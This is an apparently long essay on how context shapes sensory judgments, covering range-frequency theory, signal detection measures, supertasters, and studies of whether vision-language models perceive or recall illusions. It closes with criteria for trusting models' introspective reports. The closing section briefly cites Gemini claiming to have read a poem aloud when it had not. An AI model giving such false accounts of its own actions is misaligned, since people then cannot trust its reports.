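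The test can also miss a real change in how a weight feels, because a person who recognises the weight and remembers calling it "8 ounces" may repeat that answer. Matching avoids this by asking the person to choose, from several comparison weights, the one that feels equal to the weight in question, instead of giving a number. But if a heavy series makes everything feel lighter by the same proportion, the comparison weights will feel lighter too, and the person will choose the same match as before. An unchanged match is therefore evidence against a perceptual shift only if the series can't affect how the comparison weights feel, which is hard to arrange when the same hand lifts them all.

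### Range and rank

Allen Parducci developed a more precise account of the ratings from 1963 onwards. In his range-frequency theory, a rating is a compromise between where a stimulus lies in the range and how many of the other stimuli it exceeds:

$$J = wR + (1 - w)F$$

*J* is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight *w* determines how much the range counts. *R* is the position in the range, and *F* is the position in the ranking. For a stimulus *S* that ranks *k*th from the bottom in a set of *N*,

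$$R = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad F = \frac{k - 1}{N - 1}.$$

For example, a stimulus of 5 might appear in two sets of nine stimuli that both run from 1 to 9, with *w* = 0.5. Its position in the range would be (5 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.5 in both sets.

| Set | Rank of the 5 | *R* | *F* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, **5**, 9 | 8th | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.69 |
| 1, **5**, 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5, 9 | 2nd | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.31 |

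On a seven-point scale, these judgments are about 5.1 and 2.9, so the rating of the same stimulus changes by more than two points even though both ends of the range stay the same.

Helson's theory predicts a shift in the same direction here, because the average is 3.5 in one set and 6.5 in the other. His theory and Parducci's differ when the averages are equal. In the set 1, 1.5, 2, 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 8.5, 9, the average is 5 and the 5 ranks fourth from the bottom. In the set 1, 1.5, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 8, 8.5, 9, the average is also 5, but the 5 ranks sixth. If the adaptation level is a plain average, Helson's theory predicts the same rating for the 5 in both sets. Parducci's formula gives it 0.44 in the first set and 0.56 in the second.

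A rating of this kind, like "warm" in the temperature example, is ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know the comparison set. In the table, 7.5 gets a rating of 0.72 in the second set, nearly the same as 5 gets in the first.

*Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (Sherif, Taub and Hovland, 1958) reports an effect that the formula doesn't capture. Participants rated weights on a six-point scale, with and without an extra anchor weight. The anchor was at least as heavy as the heaviest weight in the series, and the researchers described it as belonging to the top category. A much heavier anchor lowered the ratings of the other weights, as range-frequency theory predicts, since a wider range reduces *R*. But an anchor equal to the heaviest weight, or just above it, raised the ratings. Perhaps people who had learned that a certain weight counts as a 6 were readier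 to use 6 for weights that felt similar. If so, the anchor changed how they used the labels, which would support Stevens's view. But the ratings could also have risen because the weights felt heavier.

Nor does a good fit between Parducci's formula and the ratings decide the dispute with Helson. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) write the theory in a form that makes the difficulty easier to see:

$$G_{ik} = J_k(s_i)$$

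*G* is the rating of stimulus *i* in context *k*, and *s* is the stimulus's subjective value. This assumes that context affects only *J*, the function that turns subjective values into ratings. A fixed function could produce the same ratings if the subjective values changed with context.

Mellers and Birnbaum studied ratings of hypothetical students based on their exam scores. The assumption is natural for materials like these, because a score of 70 doesn't look like a smaller number when the rest of the class did well, although it may earn a lower rating. For weights and lines, researchers need another way to estimate *s*, such as asking people to judge the difference between two stimuli. In experiments that did this within a single sense, the spacing of the stimuli changed the ratings but not the estimated values, which supports something close to Stevens's view. But when people judged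 stimuli across two senses, both the range and the spacing changed the estimated values.

### Comparisons without "long" or "blue"

The shift persists when people simply say which of two lines is longer, which suggests that it doesn't come only from how they use words like "long". In *Differential effects of stimulus context on perceived length*, Armstrong and Marks (1997) showed people a horizontal line and a vertical one and asked which was longer. They made the horizontals in the set mostly long and the verticals mostly short, or the reverse. People were more likely to judge a given vertical line longer than a given horizontal one in the first case. People usually see a vertical line as a little longer than an equal horizontal one, and the size of this illusion ranged from about 3% to about 15% depending on the set.

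This has been interpreted as perceptual attenuation, in which exposure to long lines in one orientation makes lines in that orientation look shorter. The result is a problem for Stevens because the word "longer" applies to both lines at once, with no separate standard for each.

It doesn't rule out every effect on the answers, though. In a set with long horizontals and short verticals, the correct answer is usually "horizontal". Someone who expects to give the two answers about equally often might choose "vertical" whenever the lines look nearly equal. This would produce the same shift without any change in how the lines look. Researchers could rule this out by telling participants how often each answer is correct, or by having them adjust one line until it looks equal to the other.

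*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) found that changing how often blue stimuli appeared shifted the boundary of what people called "blue". Both range-frequency theory and a rival theory, in which people keep adjusting their criterion for an answer, could predict the size and time course of the shift. In another task, participants judged how similar colours were without naming them, and the researchers used these judgments to map the colours, placing similar ones closer together. The map differed depending on whether the two categories were equally common or 90% of the colours came from one of them. A bias towards the word "blue" couldn't directly explain this difference, since nobody had to use the word. But people may judge similarity partly by silently sorting colours into categories, so the colours may not have looked any different to them.

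### Two explanations with the same score

Many psychologists hoped to separate perception from response with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people tell two things apart from how willing they are to give a certain answer. Suppose people see lines of 5 and 7 centimetres and call each one long or short. A hit is a long line called "long", and a false alarm is a short line called "long". The usual measures are

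$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = z(H) + z(F).$$

*H* and *F* are the rates of hits and false alarms, and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A high *d′* means that the person distinguishes the lines well. A high *c*, in this version, means a tendency to answer "long". (Textbooks usually multiply *c* by −½, which makes no difference to the argument.)

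Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* why it is a mistake to take a change in *d′* as a sign that perception changed and a change in *c* as a sign that only the answers did, as researchers often have. They use the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. The following figures assume, as their simulation does, that a line's apparent length varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 centimetres.

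| Case | Average apparent lengths | Called "long" above | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tails | 5 and 7 cm | 6 cm | 80% | 20% | 1.67 | 0 |
| Outward tails make both lines look 0.8 cm longer | 5.8 and 7.8 cm | 6 cm | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Tails change only the answers | 5 and 7 cm | 5.2 cm | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The illusion and the change of answering policy predict the same rates of hits and false alarms. Those rates depend only on where the apparent lengths fall relative to the cut-off, and that position shifts by 0.8 centimetres in both cases. Collecting more data therefore wouldn't tell the two explanations apart.

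The match is exact only if the tails lengthen both lines by the same amount. Witt and colleagues describe their simulated illusion as adding or subtracting 13% of the line's length. If each line changed by 13% of its own length, outward tails would widen the apparent gap to 2.26 centimetres and inward tails would narrow it to 1.74, giving a *d′* of 1.88 and 1.45. Most of the illusion would still appear in *c*, so the usual rule would still fail. Colorado State University's *Demos and Code* lists a 2016 erratum to the paper, but the figures in the table follow from the equations and don't depend on the published simulation.

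Researchers have disagreed about conclusions based on this rule. When two discs move towards each other, cross and continue, people are more likely to report that the discs bounced if they hear a sound as the discs meet. Grove and colleagues found in 2012 that the sound changed *c* but not *d′*. They concluded that it affected decisions, and saw no sign that it affected perception. Witt and colleagues reply that the sound would have changed the measures in the same way if it had made the discs look as though they bounced.

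In one illusion, two beeps make a single flash look like two. Researchers had treated it as perceptual because *d′* was lower with two beeps than with none. But *d′* was about the same with one beep (0.83) as with two (0.73), while *c* went from about −1.24 to 2.08. The usual rule treats a change in *d′* as perceptual and a change in *c* as response bias, so the illusion would be perceptual when compared with silence and a response bias when compared with one beep. There is convincing evidence of other kinds that the illusion is perceptual. If so, a perceptual effect can appear mainly in *c*.

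Witt and colleagues allow one exception. When the task is to detect whether a signal is present, a manipulation may change how the signal looks without affecting trials that contain no signal. They say that *d′* then reflects perception and *c* reflects only decisions. This isn't quite right by the formulas above, because making the signal look stronger raises *H* and leaves *F* unchanged, which changes both *d′* and *c*. The false-alarm rate is more useful here because it stays the same if only the signal's appearance changes, and rises if the person has become more willing to say yes.

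The exception doesn't help much with comparison sets, because there is always a weight in the hand or a line on the screen, and a heavier series may change how every weight feels. Morgan and colleagues also found in 2012 that observers can deliberately shift their answers without losing sensitivity, so an unchanged *d′* isn't even good evidence that the shift was involuntary. Witt and colleagues recommend using designs that leave less room for response bias and adding other kinds of measure, such as brain imaging or what people do with the object. For weights, one could measure how hard people grip as they lift. A change in grip after a heavy series would be hard to attribute to how people use the word "heavy", though it might reflect how heavy they expected the weight to be rather than how it felt.

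### When two people mean different things by "very strong"

So far, the experimenter has controlled the comparison set. But people also compare things with everything they have tasted, lifted or felt before. This matters little when one person rates several things, but it can make comparisons between different people's ratings misleading.

Bartoshuk (2000), in *Comparing Sensory Experience Across Individuals*, describes supertasters, people who have unusually intense taste sensations for genetic and anatomical reasons. If a supertaster and an ordinary taster both rate a cola as "very sweet", the supertaster may be having a much stronger sensation. Adding more labels doesn't solve the problem. Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2004), in *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales*, point out that the relative distances between labels such as "weak" and "strong" hardly change from one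 kind of sensation to another, but the intensities the labels stand for do change. For example, a very strong scent of roses is much less intense than a very strong headache. The whole scale stretches or shrinks depending on the kind of sensation, and it can also vary in this way between people.

Studies using ordinary scales seemed to show that obese people taste sweetness and fat normally and like fat, but not sweetness, more than other people do. Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2006) argue in *Psychophysics of sweet and fat perception in obesity* that these comparisons are invalid because the meaning of a scale's labels depends on a person's experience with the food. They propose having people rate their sensations and preferences in a context unrelated to the food being studied.

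Magnitude matching is one way to do this. People rate the food and some unrelated standard, such as the loudness of a tone, on a single scale of intensity. Suppose that a person's ratings equal their sensation multiplied by a personal factor *k*, which reflects how they use numbers. Dividing one rating by the other removes the factor:

$$\frac{k\, s_{\text{cola}}}{k\, s_{\text{tone}}} = \frac{s_{\text{cola}}}{s_{\text{tone}}}$$

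Suppose the tone produces a sensation of 20 for both an ordinary taster and a supertaster, while the cola produces 20 for the ordinary taster and 40 for the supertaster. The ratio of cola to tone is then 1 for the ordinary taster and 2 for the supertaster. If they had instead rated the cola on a scale from no sweetness to the most they had ever tasted, both might have given it a 5 out of 10.

The method depends on the standard feeling about equally intense to both groups. If supertasters also heard the tone as twice as loud, their ratio would be 1 and the difference would disappear. Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude* reports that supertasters also feel more burn from chili and more creaminess from ice cream, so either would be a poor standard. Loudness is a better choice because there is no obvious reason for it to vary with taste. But matching taste to sound is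 a judgment across two senses, the kind in which the range and spacing of the stimuli changed the estimated subjective values, so an experimenter would still have to give both groups the same foods and the same tones.

No standard is certain to feel the same to everyone. The Association for Psychological Science's *On Self Reports*, a defence of rating scales, notes that Bartoshuk herself doubts anyone will find a perfect standard. It argues that it is arbitrary to abandon adjective scales for being imperfect when every method has flaws. That is a fair defence of using them, but the flaws matter more for some questions than for others. If someone tastes two colas in the same session and rates one as sweeter, the comparison doesn't depend on what "very sweet" means to them. But if two people rate the same cola, their ratings may differ only because they mean different things by "very sweet",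 and neither can correct for that by answering more carefully.

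## Asking how something looks and how it is, in people and in vision-language models

A person can also give two different answers about the same object when the question changes but the view doesn't. She may hold up a finger and thumb to show how big a distant tree looks, then guess twenty metres when asked how big it is. Neither answer is wrong, and no rating scale or comparison set has changed. But the two answers don't reveal whether her visual system represents the tree's real size, the small part of the view it fills, or both.

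Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also give different answers to the two questions. Their training text includes many discussions of optical illusions, so a model's answer that one line looks longer may only repeat what people say about a famous illusion.

### Matching the light or matching the paper

The clearest human cases involve colour, and they are easiest to follow with greys. The light *L* that reaches the eye from a surface is the light *E* falling on it multiplied by the fraction ρ that it reflects:

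$$L = \rho E$$

Suppose a sheet of grey paper reflects half the light. Under a lamp that gives 100 units, it sends 50 to the eye, and under a lamp that gives 60, it sends 30. An observer looks at the sheet under the bright lamp and adjusts a patch under the dim one. To match the light, she should set the patch to 50. To match the paper, she should set it to 30. If her setting is *m*, a simple score for how far she allows for the lighting is

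$$\text{constancy} = \frac{50 - m}{50 - 30}.$$

A setting of 45 scores 25%, and a setting of 35 scores 75%. Colour constancy is the tendency to see a surface's colour as unchanged when the lighting changes.

In 1986, Arend and Reeves gave three observers both tasks, using coloured patterns on a monitor that simulated papers under different lights. The observers either matched the hue and saturation of two patches or made one patch look as if it were cut from the same piece of paper as the other. The hue and saturation matches showed little constancy, but two of the three observers made paper matches that were close to perfect constancy. *Color constancy in real-world settings*, a review, reports constancy scores of 13% to 50% for experiments of this kind. Constancy was again lower when observers matched the patches' appearance than when they matched the paper. The review suggests that the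 scores were low partly because both lights were always in view, so the observers' eyes couldn't adapt fully to either.

Troost and De Weert (1991) replicated the effect of the instructions twice. On their account, observers rely on sensory information alone unless the display lets them separate the lighting from the objects. Instructions that mention papers and lights supply the missing interpretation, and the matches then reflect both the sensory information and the interpretation. If so, observers partly infer their answer about the paper. An observer might think, "The light is yellower on that side, so the same paper would look yellower there," and adjust the patch accordingly. Troost and De Weert saw this sensitivity to instructions as a reason to try another task, in which observers named the patch's colour.

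In one experiment in *Human color constancy in cast shadows*, nine of the twelve observers were new to the subject. The researchers gave them careful instructions and practice trials because the matching criterion can still change the result so much.

V. R. Carlson and other psychologists used a similar approach to study judgments of size. *Development of size constancy in children* describes an experiment in which Rapoport asked people aged 5 to 20 for either an object's real size or its apparent size. Children aged 5 to 9 underestimated size by similar amounts whichever question they heard. From the age of 10, people's estimates were closer to the real size when Rapoport asked for it. Only the answers about real size improved with age, so the gap between the two answers seems to develop as children get older. This could be because younger children don't understand that the questions differ,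 or because older ones have learned to correct for distance.

### What a tilted coin looks like

A round coin tilted away from the viewer casts an elliptical image on the retina. At a tilt of θ, the ellipse's width is about cos θ times its height, so at 60° it is about half as wide as it is tall. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether such a coin looks elliptical.

Morales and Firestone sort views about how a tilted coin looks into two camps in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*. Christopher Peacocke, Alva Noë and Susanna Schellenberg, among others, hold that the coin shares some aspect of its appearance with an ellipse seen head-on. A. D. Smith and Eric Schwitzgebel deny this. Schwitzgebel says that to him the coin looks "not elliptical at all, in any sense". More reports are unlikely to end the dispute, because everyone involved has looked at tilted coins and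 is presumably sincere.

Even if everyone agreed that the coin looked elliptical in a way, vision might represent only a circle. A state that represents "circular, and tilted by 60°" is enough for the viewer to say both how the coin is and how it looks. She can report the circle, or work out the outline of a circle at that tilt. Similarly, someone who knows ρ and *E* can give either the paper's colour or the light it sends to the eye.

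Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived*, give a different reason not to infer that vision represents two shapes. They distinguish what vision represents, the coin's real shape and tilt, from how vision represents it, which depends on the retinal image. On their view, people can be conscious of something elliptical because they sense the projected shape without perceiving it. Burge and Burge add that introspection can't distinguish perceiving from merely sensing, so reports of an elliptical look wouldn't settle whether vision represents two shapes.

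Schwitzgebel distrusts such reports for a broader reason. He argues that people are poor judges of their own conscious experience, even when they pay attention and have plenty of time. For example, many people believe that they see most of the scene before them clearly. But if they look straight ahead and bring a playing card in from the side, they can't identify it until it is almost in front of them. Someone could reply that this tests how much detail they can use, and that the edge of their view might look clear without supplying much detail. But the result surprises most people, which suggests that they were wrong about what seeing is like.

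Schwitzgebel suspects that the idea that a tilted coin looks elliptical comes partly from comparing vision to painting and photography, since a tilted coin in a photograph really is an elliptical patch. Ancient Greek writers, who compared vision to the mark a signet ring leaves in wax, seem to have been less inclined to describe appearances this way. If he is right, some of what people say about how things look is also a learned way of talking. His own report is open to the same suspicion, since a person who believes that vision presents solid objects may be inclined to say that the coin looks round. He admits that the experience baffles him and is pessimistic about resolving the dispute.

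### Search times instead of reports

Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone tried to avoid these reports in 2020. In nine experiments, people saw two objects and had to find the ellipse facing them. The other object was a circular coin, either facing them or rotated so that its outline matched the ellipse. They took longer to find the ellipse when the coin was rotated. In studies of visual search, people take longer to find a red square among red triangles than among blue ones because the square and the red triangles share a colour. By the same reasoning, the rotated coin should be more distracting if it shares something with the ellipse.

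Burge and Burge object that the two conditions differ in more than this similarity. The outlines alone show which object is which when the coin faces the viewer, but they match when it is rotated, so people have to rely on shading, reflections and the visible rim. Burge and Burge think these cues are weaker and less reliable, which would make people slower whether or not vision represents an ellipse. The researchers could not have removed these cues, because the two objects would then have been impossible to tell apart.

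Burge and Burge also point out that people made more mistakes with the rotated coin. In the first experiment, accuracy was 94.6% with the rotated coin and 98.5% with the other. Across the experiments, larger slowdowns tended to come with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of 0.91). Burge and Burge take this as an ordinary result that needs no new explanation. Morales and Firestone reply that they would expect mistakes if the coin resembles the ellipse. Accuracy would have been a problem for their view only if people had been slower but more accurate, since that would suggest extra caution.

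Morales and Firestone acknowledge that the objection about weak cues is more serious. They answer that rims and shading should make the task easier, since anyone who sees a rim can reject that object at once. They also point out that the slowdown remained when people had to look at the objects for a full second before responding. It also remained in experiments with real wooden coins, which stayed in front of people for nearly half an hour and whose shapes everyone had identified perfectly beforehand without time pressure.

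These results make it hard to believe that people were slow only because they had trouble working out the real shapes. They are good evidence that the tilted coin resembles an ellipse in some way, but they don't show that vision represents two shapes. Morales and Firestone say their results can't distinguish a represented ellipse from a lingering effect of the retinal image. Burge and Burge agree that people are commonly aware of something elliptical when they look at a tilted plate, so the two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests.

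Search times also don't show directly how anything looks, because a similarity that slows a search might not be conscious. Henke and Weksler discuss this possibility in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*. Schwitzgebel could accept the slowdown and still say that the coin looks simply round.

Morales and Firestone propose a further test. When people glimpse a red square beside a green triangle, they sometimes report a green square, as if vision had attached a feature to the wrong object. If being elliptical is a feature that vision represents, people might occasionally attribute it to an object next to the tilted coin. If being elliptical is only part of how vision represents a circle, they shouldn't make that mistake.

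Reaction times can serve a similar purpose for size. In *Developmental Trajectories of Size Constancy as Implicitly Examined by Simple Reaction Times*, Sperandio (2021) showed children and adults a small tennis ball nearby or a large one further away, both filling the same angle of view. They only had to respond as soon as a ball appeared. The test relies on the assumption that people respond faster to things that look bigger, but a five-year-old can take it without understanding the difference between real and apparent size.

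### Real differences that models call illusions

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked models both questions about pictures of 14 kinds of illusion. One prompt asked what features the figure really had, regardless of how it appeared to the model. The other asked how the figure appeared, regardless of what the model thought it was really like.

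In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal red circles look unequal because small black circles surround one and large ones surround the other. Shinozaki and colleagues drew a fake version, in which the circle that looks bigger really is bigger. The right answer about appearance is the same in both versions, but the right answer about actual size changes. A third set of pictures left out the black circles, or whatever else produced the illusion. Fifty-two people answered the same questions about a selection of the pictures.

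| Pictures and answers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions, both answers right | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Fake illusions, both answers right | 14.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake illusions, only the appearance right | 81.0% | 94.1% | 0% |
| Fake illusions with the surroundings removed, both answers right | 52.4% | 11.8% | 100% |

The results for fake illusions cover only the pictures whose genuine versions the model had answered correctly, which comes to 21 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude. Two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, seldom got both answers right even for genuine illusions.

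GPT-4o seems to distinguish appearance from reality better than people do if only the genuine illusions are counted, but it usually called the circles in the fake version equal, although one was plainly larger. If it had memorized that the circles in this figure are equal but look unequal, it would give both right answers for the genuine illusion and make this same mistake on the fake one. Shinozaki and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o may have been relying on such knowledge. They are less sure about Claude, which did almost as badly without the black circles that could cue knowledge of the illusion.

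On those plain pictures, Claude answered correctly in 88.2% of cases that one shape appeared different from the other, then answered wrongly about how they actually were, so it had registered the difference. I suspect the prompts themselves suggested an illusion, since there is little reason to ask how two circles look "regardless" of how they are unless the answers differ. Claude also made the opposite mistake on a quarter of the plain pictures that corresponded to genuine illusions, where nothing misleading remained. It gave the right answer about the actual features and the wrong one about the appearance.

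In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the role of memory on a larger scale, with 15 models and 27 illusions. They gradually altered each figure so that its usual answer became false, and made matching controls without the parts that cause the illusion. They asked every question in two opposite forms, such as whether two lines were the same and whether they were different. A model scored a point only if it got both right, so it couldn't do well by always saying yes.

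| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

*R* is the change in accuracy between original and altered illusions divided by the change between original and altered controls. For GPT-5, that is 87.27 / 44.31, or 1.97. Sun and colleagues interpret values well above 1 as a sign that memory of the illusion has overridden what is in the image. Qwen's value is low because it was already doing badly on the original illusions, so a low value doesn't mean that a model sees well.

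GPT-5's drop is too large for poor vision alone to explain, but poor vision probably contributed. GPT-5 failed on nearly half of the altered controls, which contained nothing to trigger a memory. Its accuracy on these controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations grew stronger. Larger differences should be easier to see, so this fall makes the controls a less certain measure of ordinary vision.

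Sun and colleagues then told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On the illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 percentage points for altered figures and fell by 84 for originals. They think the instruction made it switch from memory to vision. But GPT-5 may have become more likely to answer "different" whatever the figure, which is right for the altered figures and wrong for the originals. It could also reasonably have taken the instruction to judge by "direct visual perception" as a question about how the lines look. If the illusion affects it, the equal lines would look different, and the scoring would count that answer as a mistake. Sun and colleagues asked only whether the shapes were the same, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

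### Telling a model that the lines are equal

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, kept both questions, how something looks and how it is, and varied what the model knew. He made 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions and collected 460,800 one-word answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking on and off. One was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines have fins at their ends.

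Watanabe asked about each drawing in eight ways. He asked neutrally which line looked longer, asked it again with a warning not to be fooled, and asked which line was actually longer. In three others, he told the model that the figure was an illusion, what kind it was, or what it was called. In another, he said the lines were equal and asked which looked longer "even so". In the last, he falsely said that the line that normally looks shorter was slightly longer.

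Besides the ordinary illusions, he drew reversed versions, in which the fins or other surroundings favoured the opposite answer, and controls without them. For the 13 illusions that involve choosing between two sides, he measured

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{illusion side}}}{n_{\text{illusion side}} + n_{\text{other side}}}.$$

Answers of "same" don't count towards *D*. A model that always answered "top" would score 0.5, because "top" is the illusion side in half the drawings. A score of 1 means that whenever the model picked a side, it picked the illusion side.

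| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the fact | Illusion answers after hearing the truth | *D* after hearing the truth | Illusions with an effect due to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

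The models nearly always avoided the illusion answer when Watanabe asked how the lines were, and usually gave it when he asked how they looked. As in people, knowing the truth didn't remove the illusion answer. The wording produced some of these answers, since "even so" invites the model to pick a side. But for every setting except Haiku without thinking, the values of *D* show that which side the model picked usually depended on the drawing.

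For several other figures, the models' reports depended on recognizing the figure. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect for people, the models still reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time. They also reported movement or shimmering in versions of two motion illusions that don't produce the effect in people. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models answered. In these reports about appearance, the models are almost certainly repeating what they learned about how people describe the illusions.

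The rotating snakes, a still image that seems to turn, gave a mixed result. All the models usually said that even the harmless version rotated. But under the neutral question, 99% of Sonnet's choices with thinking on matched the direction of rotation that the pattern of light and dark predicts for people. Sonnet may have both recognised the figure and responded to details of the image.

Watanabe's use of a false statement gives some idea of how firmly the answers hold. On the controls, Sonnet chose the side the false statement favoured about 84% of the time. On the illusions, the models went against the statement in 81% to 87% of their choices. This shows that the drawing had more influence than the statement, though someone who knew the Müller-Lyer illusion only from a textbook could answer the same way.

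The evidence about the physical question also leaves open whether a model answers "same" because it has measured the lines or because it remembers that the lines in such figures are equal. When Watanabe tested the models on drawings with a real difference of 10%, they named the larger side in 77% to 100% of cases. But those drawings had no fins or other misleading surroundings, and the percentages come from the neutral question about how things look. The older models failed when a familiar figure contained a real difference. Watanabe didn't test Sonnet or Haiku on such figures, so his results don't show whether they would succeed.

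### Two contents, one content or learned talk

When a model's two answers differ, at least three explanations are possible. Suppose a model says that the lines in a Müller-Lyer figure are equal and that the top one looks longer:

- **Two contents:** one internal state represents the lines as equal, while another represents the top line as longer.
- **One content, two rules:** a single state represents the top line as, say, 5% longer. The model ignores differences below 8% when asked how the lines are, but reports them when asked how they look.
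- **Learned talk:** the model represents equal lines with fins on them, and has learned that people say the line with outward fins looks longer.

All three fit Watanabe's main results. Under each, reversing the fins changes the answer, and so does asking about the fact instead of the appearance. New drawings don't rule out learned talk, because a rule about outward fins also applies to drawings the model has never seen.

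Researchers could separate some of these explanations by changing the real lengths while keeping the fins. In the following example, I assume that the fins add 5 percentage points to the top line's represented length, and that learned talk depends only on the fins.

| Real length of the top line | Represented difference | Which looks longer, from that state | Which looks longer, from learned talk |
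|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the bottom line | +5% | Top | Top |
| 5% shorter | 0 | Same | Top |
| 8% shorter | −3% | Bottom | Top |

The model's answers about how the lines are could then help show whether its internal states have one content or two. If the top line is really 4% longer, a single biased state represents it as 9% longer, and the model should call it longer. If it is really 4% shorter, the same state represents it as 1% longer, and the model should call the lines equal. If the model can also use a second, accurate state, it should treat the two cases alike, calling the lines equal in both or unequal in both.

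Neither Shinozaki and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues measured how the answers to both questions change together in this way. Their results favour learned talk for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which mostly kept to the familiar answer when the figure changed. For Sonnet and the Müller-Lyer lines, all three explanations remain open. Both Watanabe and Shinozaki and colleagues note that simpler image networks reproduce several illusions without having learned to talk about them, which is one reason to take a biased internal state seriously. A vision-language model might acquire a similar bias while processing the image. But a model could also produce the same pattern of answers through learned talk that combines the fins with the lengths in a more sophisticated way, so answers alone may not be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

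Small differences in wording can also change answers. In *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, Farzulla (2026) asked two models to play different roles while naming objects in photographs and their uses. Changing the role altered one model's answers less than rewording the question did, while the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant in the other model. Comparing "looks" with "is" therefore requires several wordings of each. Watanabe used three, so his large effects are unlikely to come from one awkward phrase.

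In people, search and reaction times can help because they don't depend on how someone understands "looks". The illusion studies of models have mostly used controls, reversed figures and real differences for this purpose. These are useful, but they check the model's reports against other reports. Sun and colleagues come closest to a separate measure. They plotted two Qwen models' internal representations of the altered figures, and the larger model's representations clearly separated the different strengths of alteration. Yet that model got only 17.8% of the altered illusions right, so information about the change had apparently reached its representations without guiding its answers. The plot doesn't show whether the model represented the figure as it was or as people see it, since images with different pixels may well remain distinguishable inside a model either way.

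None of the three studies trained a probe to classify the relative lengths of plain lines from a model's activations and then applied it to equal lines with fins. If the probe classified the top line as longer, the bias would exist before the model answered. But the fins might instead cause a probe trained on plain lines to misclassify them, so researchers would also need to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers about appearance and fact change. If the altered state guides only the answer about appearance, the answer about fact should stay the same.

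The studies also didn't try a version of the coin search. A model's response time is hard to compare with a person's, but researchers could measure how often the model picks the wrong object, or how much probability it assigns to that choice, when the ellipse appears beside a rotated coin and when it appears beside one facing the viewer. The instructions wouldn't need to mention appearances. A model that represented only the coins' real shapes should do equally well on both tasks, unless the rotation made the real shape harder to work out. Burge and Burge raised that objection about people.

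## Which kind of report to trust, and on what grounds

In all the experiments so far, researchers checked reports against other evidence, such as the vector they had injected, a probe's reading or the time people took to find an ellipse. These checks exposed different faults, so no single test is enough to decide which type of report to trust. A rating may depend on the right state but respond just as strongly to another one, and a description may fit an activation well but add nothing to what was already clear from the text.

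### What a trustworthy report has to do

A report should depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing only the state would change the report. Gemini's claim to have read its elephant poem aloud can't have depended on the reading, because the reading never happened. Numeric ratings mostly meet this requirement. *Don't Ask* found that steering a model towards a state such as happiness moved its rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But some of that movement may have little to do with the intended state. When the researchers also steered two small Llama models in 20 random directions with the same strength, only four of the eight intended effects were larger than all the random ones.

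A report should also stay the same when the context changes but the state doesn't. Konrad's misleading examples shifted models' answers towards the wrong emotion even though he had already recorded the right answer. In Zou and colleagues' trials without an injection, shuffling the answer labels made Llama-3.1-8B report an injection much more often.

A report should also vary with the state it describes, not with other states. The ratings in *Don't Ask* mostly fail this test. A rating was more closely associated with the probe for its own state than with the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Similarity between the probes' directions explained only about 3% of the variation in associations between ratings and other states' probes,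 so the mismatches probably do not arise because the probes measure nearly the same thing.

Asking for the report shouldn't alter the state it describes. When a model was about to give a rating, the probe's score differed from its score at the start of the next ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. But a question about the length of the model's last response, which also called for a digit, shifted the score just as far. Much of the shift may therefore come from preparing to give any number. Either way, the model is in a different state when it gives the rating than it is in the ordinary conversation.

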